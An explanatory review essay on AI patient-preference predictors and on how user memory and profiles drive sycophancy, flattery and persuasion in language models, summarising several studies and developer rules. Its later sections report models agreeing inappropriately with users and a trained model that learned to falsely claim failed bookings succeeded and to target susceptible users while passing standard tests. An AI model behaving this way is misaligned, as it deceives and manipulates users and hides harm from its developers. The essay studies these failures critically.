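Many people like the idea of a predictor. The review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked 1,169 people whether they would want one to play a part in decisions if a car accident left them unable to decide. Of these, 78.9% said yes and 15.2% said no. Supporters hoped to get the treatment they would have wanted, to spare their relatives some of the burden, or both. In a separate study of 26 experienced surrogates, 21 were in favour. Objections included concerns that hospitals might use predictors to limit expensive care and that the predictions might be biased against minorities.

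People who support using a predictor as part of the process may not want it to decide. Some may care more about who decides than about which treatment they get. Someone who would rather have their wife choose, even if she chooses wrongly, has a preference that a treatment predictor doesn't measure, and substituted judgment seems to require respecting that preference too. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in their advance directive whether they want a chosen person or a predictor to decide.

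Relatives don't always follow a patient's wishes even when they know them. In a national survey described in Nicholas (2024), *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, respondents were more likely to say a surrogate should choose comfort care for a patient with dementia, even if the patient had asked in writing for treatment to prolong life. For patients without dementia, they leaned towards prolonging life, even if the patient had asked for comfort care. Better predictions of a patient's wishes can't fix this, because the respondents already knew what the patient had asked for.

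### Choosing in advance

Funer and Hempeler argue that a decision a person has made carries more weight than even a very accurate prediction of it, partly because a direct statement is better evidence. They also argue, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence. Someone who signs a refusal of treatment has exercised a right to decide, much as someone who signs a will has given away their property. Even a correct prediction that they would have signed is not an exercise of that right.

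Earp and colleagues accept this order of priority and defend prediction only for patients who left no clear instructions. The remaining disagreement is largely about where developers should put their effort. Funer and Hempeler want them to put at least as much work into helping people make and record their choices as into prediction, so that fewer families have to guess. But some people will always put this off, and no document covers every situation.

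The two aims can also support each other. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive while the person is still well and can correct and approve it. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. Fifteen people trained an AI agent to speak for them about their future care, and the study found 86.7% agreement with the agent. The group was small, and agreeing with an agent one has just trained is an easier test than predicting a choice years later, but the participants could still tell the agent when it was wrong.

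Such a draft becomes the person's own decision only if they read it critically. In the experiment on clarifying questions described earlier, people checked recommendations less carefully after an assistant had asked about their preferences. Someone who approves a well-phrased refusal of treatment with as little scrutiny may have signed a prediction of their wishes without deciding for themselves.

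## When does knowing a user lead to flattery or manipulation?

An assistant can be right about a user and still serve them badly, by telling them what they want to hear or by exploiting their weaknesses. Giving a model a memory profile of the user often makes it agree with them when it shouldn't, although a few models hardly change. In the largest experiment, personal facts made a model's arguments only slightly more persuasive. The most worrying result is that models rewarded during training for users' approval learned to pick out the few users they could exploit.

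### When agreement is a mistake

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Because a user who is right should be told so, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or questioned.

Suppose an assistant's memory correctly records that a user hates being contradicted. The assistant can use this to word a correction gently, or it can leave the correction out. The record is equally accurate in both cases, but only the gentle correction helps the user. Models are prone to leaving the correction out. Without any user profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of messages whose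 writers seemed open to it.

### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without information about each student. They adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so they counted a reply as sycophantic if it found no fault with the user.

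| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

The profiles summarized the same conversations, yet in three models they raised sycophancy far more than the conversations did, possibly because the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply. Some of the increase also had nothing to do with the students, since unrelated conversations written by an AI raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

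Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial memory systems, which extract short notes from conversations and supply them to a model later. The researchers generated conversations in which an invented user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on which that belief pointed to the wrong answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

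| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The notes could accurately record a belief the user had expressed, but they often left out the assistant's reply. With Mem0, models adopted the user's view on moral questions about as often when the assistant had criticised it (42%) as when it had supported it (44%). With Zep, criticism lowered the rate from 25% to 16%, so Zep seems to have kept more of the assistant's side. When the user had admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 7%. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's replies when extracting notes, or by summarising the whole conversation.

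Memory also helped when the user was right. When a model had first answered a moral question wrongly, a user's correct belief led it to the right answer in 72% to 87% of cases. The models were treating the user's beliefs as evidence of what was true, and how well that works depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

### Why one study found little effect on factual questions

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found that giving models a description of the user had little effect on whether they accepted the user's factual errors. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models about a thousand multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, each followed by the user saying they strongly believed a particular wrong answer. This cut accuracy by 14 to 15 percentage points on average. Adding a description of the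 user, with details such as age, education and personality, cut it by only about one point more. The description did not significantly change how often most models adopted the wrong answer.

These results are compatible with those of Bensal and colleagues. Kelley and Riedl's users stated their mistaken belief in both conditions, and the researchers chose the descriptions at random, so the descriptions added little information. Bensal and colleagues' notes contained the mistaken belief, yet the increase on science and medicine was only two or three points. A model that can answer a factual question correctly has a firm basis for rejecting the user's mistaken belief, which it may lack on a moral question.

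Kelley and Riedl found that, outside factual questions, the effect depended on the task. When giving personal advice, models with a description of the user were more emotionally validating but also more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem. A judge model rated the personalized reply as more accepting of that framing in only 27% of comparisons. When the user was at fault in a personal conflict, the description didn't change how much blame the models assigned. In debates, it made them more open to the user's position. A model can therefore become warmer without agreeing more, and researchers who measure only warmth or only agreement can easily mistake one for the other.

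### Does the profile have to be right?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether sycophancy depends on a model having accurate details about the user, or whether any personal details make it more agreeable. They used invented users and 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with one particular user. The models received each message with no profile, with that user's profile, or with the profile of someone as different as possible.

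The right profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The wrong one raised it by 0.35 points, which could be chance. The right profile increased it in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, so giving a model the right profile need not cause a large increase.

A long conversation with the user raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 points, and one with somebody else raised it by 2.2. A similar amount of mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5. After chatting about someone's life, a model may simply stay agreeable, whoever that person was.

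As with the wrong-user controls described earlier, the profile result could reflect accuracy or relevance, because the right profile was also more likely to be relevant to the message. To separate the two, researchers would need profiles that are relevant but false, such as one that wrongly says the user dislikes criticism.

Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate how well two of the models understood them. Models rated as understanding a student's personality better were no more likely to excuse the student's behaviour. But the better they were rated as understanding a student's political views, the more closely their explanations of political topics reflected those views. On a 4-point scale, this reflection was about a quarter to half a point higher when a model's understanding was rated very accurate than when it was rated as absent.

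An assistant can tell anyone that they did nothing wrong, but it has to know someone's politics to slant an explanation to match. Better user models may therefore make this subtler kind of flattery easier while doing little to increase the crude kind. The subtler kind is also harder to notice, since an explanation that matches what a user already thinks may just seem sensible to them.

### How much does knowing someone help to persuade them?

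Flattery leaves people's views unchanged, but a model can also use information about people to change their views. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 820 Americans each held a short online debate with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had information about the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

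People who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who lacked it. For example, if 30 in 100 people moved towards a human opponent, about 44 would move towards GPT-4. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.3% higher than with a human opponent, a difference that could be due to chance.

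Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so neither directly measures the effect of personalization. Comparing them with each other implies that the personal information raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%, but that estimate is very uncertain, since the plausible range for the 81.7% figure alone runs from 26% to 161%. Human debaters did not clearly benefit from the same information.

A much larger experiment found a much smaller effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They personalized the arguments in three ways: by giving the model the person's opinion and reasons for it, by training it on earlier personalized conversations, and by using a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. The last two methods also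 used demographic and political facts about the person.

Personalization moved people's opinions by an average of 0.43 extra points on a 100-point scale, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8 points, so personalization added roughly a twentieth of that. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

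The comparison may understate the value of knowing someone, because even the models without a profile talked to people for several turns and could learn about them. These conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from responding to what the person has just said, which also uses a user model, formed during the conversation.

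In Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote short charity appeals for 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. In two experiments, 658 and 642 participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. Each participant saw two appeals written for people like them, two written for a very different group and two written for everyone.

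In the first experiment, appeals written for the right group did not raise more than general ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general appeals and 11.0% for those written for the wrong group. Participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's appeals equally persuasive whether they were general (4.94 out of 7) or written for the right group (4.93), but rated those for the wrong group lower (4.55). The difference in ratings between the right and wrong profiles therefore arose because the wrong profile made appeals less persuasive. Both experiments used group profiles, so they test accuracy about a group's average member rather than about an individual.

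Knowing a person's momentary state may help a persuader more than knowing demographic facts about them. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and argue with a chatbot about opinions they held. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

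These differences are large, but they may not come from the chatbot reading people accurately. The chatbot with the data also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions and made more assertions. Nobody checked whether its inferences were right. A control condition with the same instructions and another person's heart rate would show whether the differences came from the person's own data or just from the more assertive style.

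### What models learn from users' approval

A model can also learn to manipulate people without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024). They trained a small language model to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. After each round, they adjusted the model to give more of the kinds of replies users liked and fewer of the kinds they disliked.

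The model began with safety training and behaved well in most situations, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking failed, for instance, users disliked hearing about it and couldn't see the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In conversations about personal problems, the researchers had susceptible users reward the model for encouraging things like drug use, and other users reward it for sound advice. The susceptible users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from these hints and encourage their harmful wishes, while still advising everyone else properly.

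The model served these users badly because it had correctly identified them as susceptible. A model that couldn't distinguish them from the other 98% of users would have had to treat everyone alike, and the 98% would have penalised it for harmful advice. Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. A developer who reads 30 randomly chosen conversations has a 55% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

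The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The users in this study were language models, and the researchers designed the models' feedback to reward harm, so the results don't show how often this would happen with real people. Real people's feedback seems to favour agreement less strongly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human judgments and found that people preferred the more agreeable of two answers only slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of that preference was for answers in which agreement was warranted. But Williams and colleagues' argument applies even if only a minority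 of people are susceptible, and an average would hide that minority.

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, because it flattered users too much. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI described flattery of users in general and did not describe the model targeting susceptible users.

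Developers can also reward agreement by accident when an AI does the marking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness, and the supportiveness scheme rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on 20 such schemes agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the schemes rewarded the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random did not consistently raise or lower the rate.

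### Three tests of manipulation

An assistant can use the same knowledge of a person to help or manipulate them, so it needs a way to tell the two apart. It helps to ask whether the influence bypasses the person's judgment, whether it would still work if they were told about it, and whose aim it serves.

Suppose an assistant has correctly worked out that a user called Leila tends to feel low on Sunday evenings. This is within reach of current systems, since the emotional-support companion described earlier could judge fairly well from text how pleasant someone's feelings were. The assistant could send her any of three messages at that time:

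| Message | Does it bypass her judgment? | Would it survive disclosure? | Whose aim does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a walk, because she once asked it to do this when she felt low | No | Yes | Hers |
| Offers a paid upgrade, because she spends more when she feels low | Yes | Almost certainly not | The company's |
| Urges her to book a check-up she keeps postponing, because she is more easily frightened about her health when she feels low | Partly | Perhaps not | Hers |

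The walk and the upgrade are easy to judge. Feeling low is a reason to take a walk if walks cheer her up, but it gives her no reason to buy an upgrade and only makes her less likely to refuse one. Offering the upgrade when she feels low therefore works by weakening her judgment.

The check-up is a harder case because the three answers conflict. Leila wants to book it, and the message may do her good. But her mood gives her no new reason to book, so a message timed to that mood works through fear. A test that considered only whose aim the message serves would allow this, along with almost any pressure that an assistant believes is for the user's own good. The assistant can avoid the problem by asking Leila on a better day whether and when she wants reminders about the check-up.

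Disclosure is the easiest of the three to apply, because the assistant can imagine adding its reason to the message. Adding "I'm suggesting a walk because you asked me to on days like this" does no damage, but adding "I'm offering this now because you spend more when you're sad" would probably lose the sale and the customer. Sycophancy often fails in the same way. Few people would value being told they did nothing wrong if the assistant explained that it said so because, according to their profile, they dislike criticism.

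But "survive disclosure" can mean that the influence still works once the person knows about it, or that the person still accepts it. The headset study suggests that these can differ. Halfway through, Wei and colleagues told participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils. Participants then rated it less persuasive, with the average falling from about 3.2 to 2.0, but they moved towards its position about as much as before. Disclosure always came at the same point, so tiredness or practice could explain part of this. Still, people may think less of an influence and be moved by it anyway, so acceptance is the better standard.

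Disclosure also has to be specific. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Similarly, Leila could read a notice that an assistant uses personal data to improve its answers and still not know why an offer arrived on a Sunday evening.

It is harder to say whose aim a message serves when a person's own aims conflict. Kelley and Riedl wrote 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with what they want now, such as saving money and buying something today. One model gave advice while another played the user and argued for the immediate preference over ten rounds. The adviser increasingly gave in. Knowing the user's personal details made no difference by itself, but the adviser gave in significantly more often when the user built those details into the argument. By giving in, the adviser served one of the user's aims, though probably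 not the one the user would endorse on reflection.

### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers the first two tests. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It also rules out flattery and encouraging people to use or rely on Claude more than is good for them.

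OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to the third test. It says a model should not steer users to advance an agenda. Its 2025 versions counted both psychological manipulation and leaving out relevant facts or viewpoints as steering. The Spec also says that models should not be sycophantic, and that they may adjust their tone to the user but not change the facts.

Both sets of rules would forbid the model from making the upgrade offer on its own initiative. But a business that builds its product on the model and wants to sell more could tell the model to make it. Anthropic's constitution prohibits such businesses from having Claude manipulate users against their own interests, for example by exploiting their emotions or creating false urgency.

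These rules cover how a model should behave, but in Williams and colleagues' experiment the model learned to manipulate users from its training reward, without being instructed to. A developer that trains on users' approval can therefore undermine its own rules without noticing. Developers also need rules about which feedback they train on, and they need to test separately how the model treats the users most likely to be exploited.

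Users also need a way to see how a system is using their data. Wei and colleagues propose that systems show when they are using sensor data to shape a reply, and let people switch this off without losing the service. Switching it off should remove both the data and the instructions to adapt. They also want systems to log the data and instructions the model had at each point. An outside auditor could then check whether Leila's mood had determined when the upgrade offer was sent, which Leila could not tell from the offer itself.
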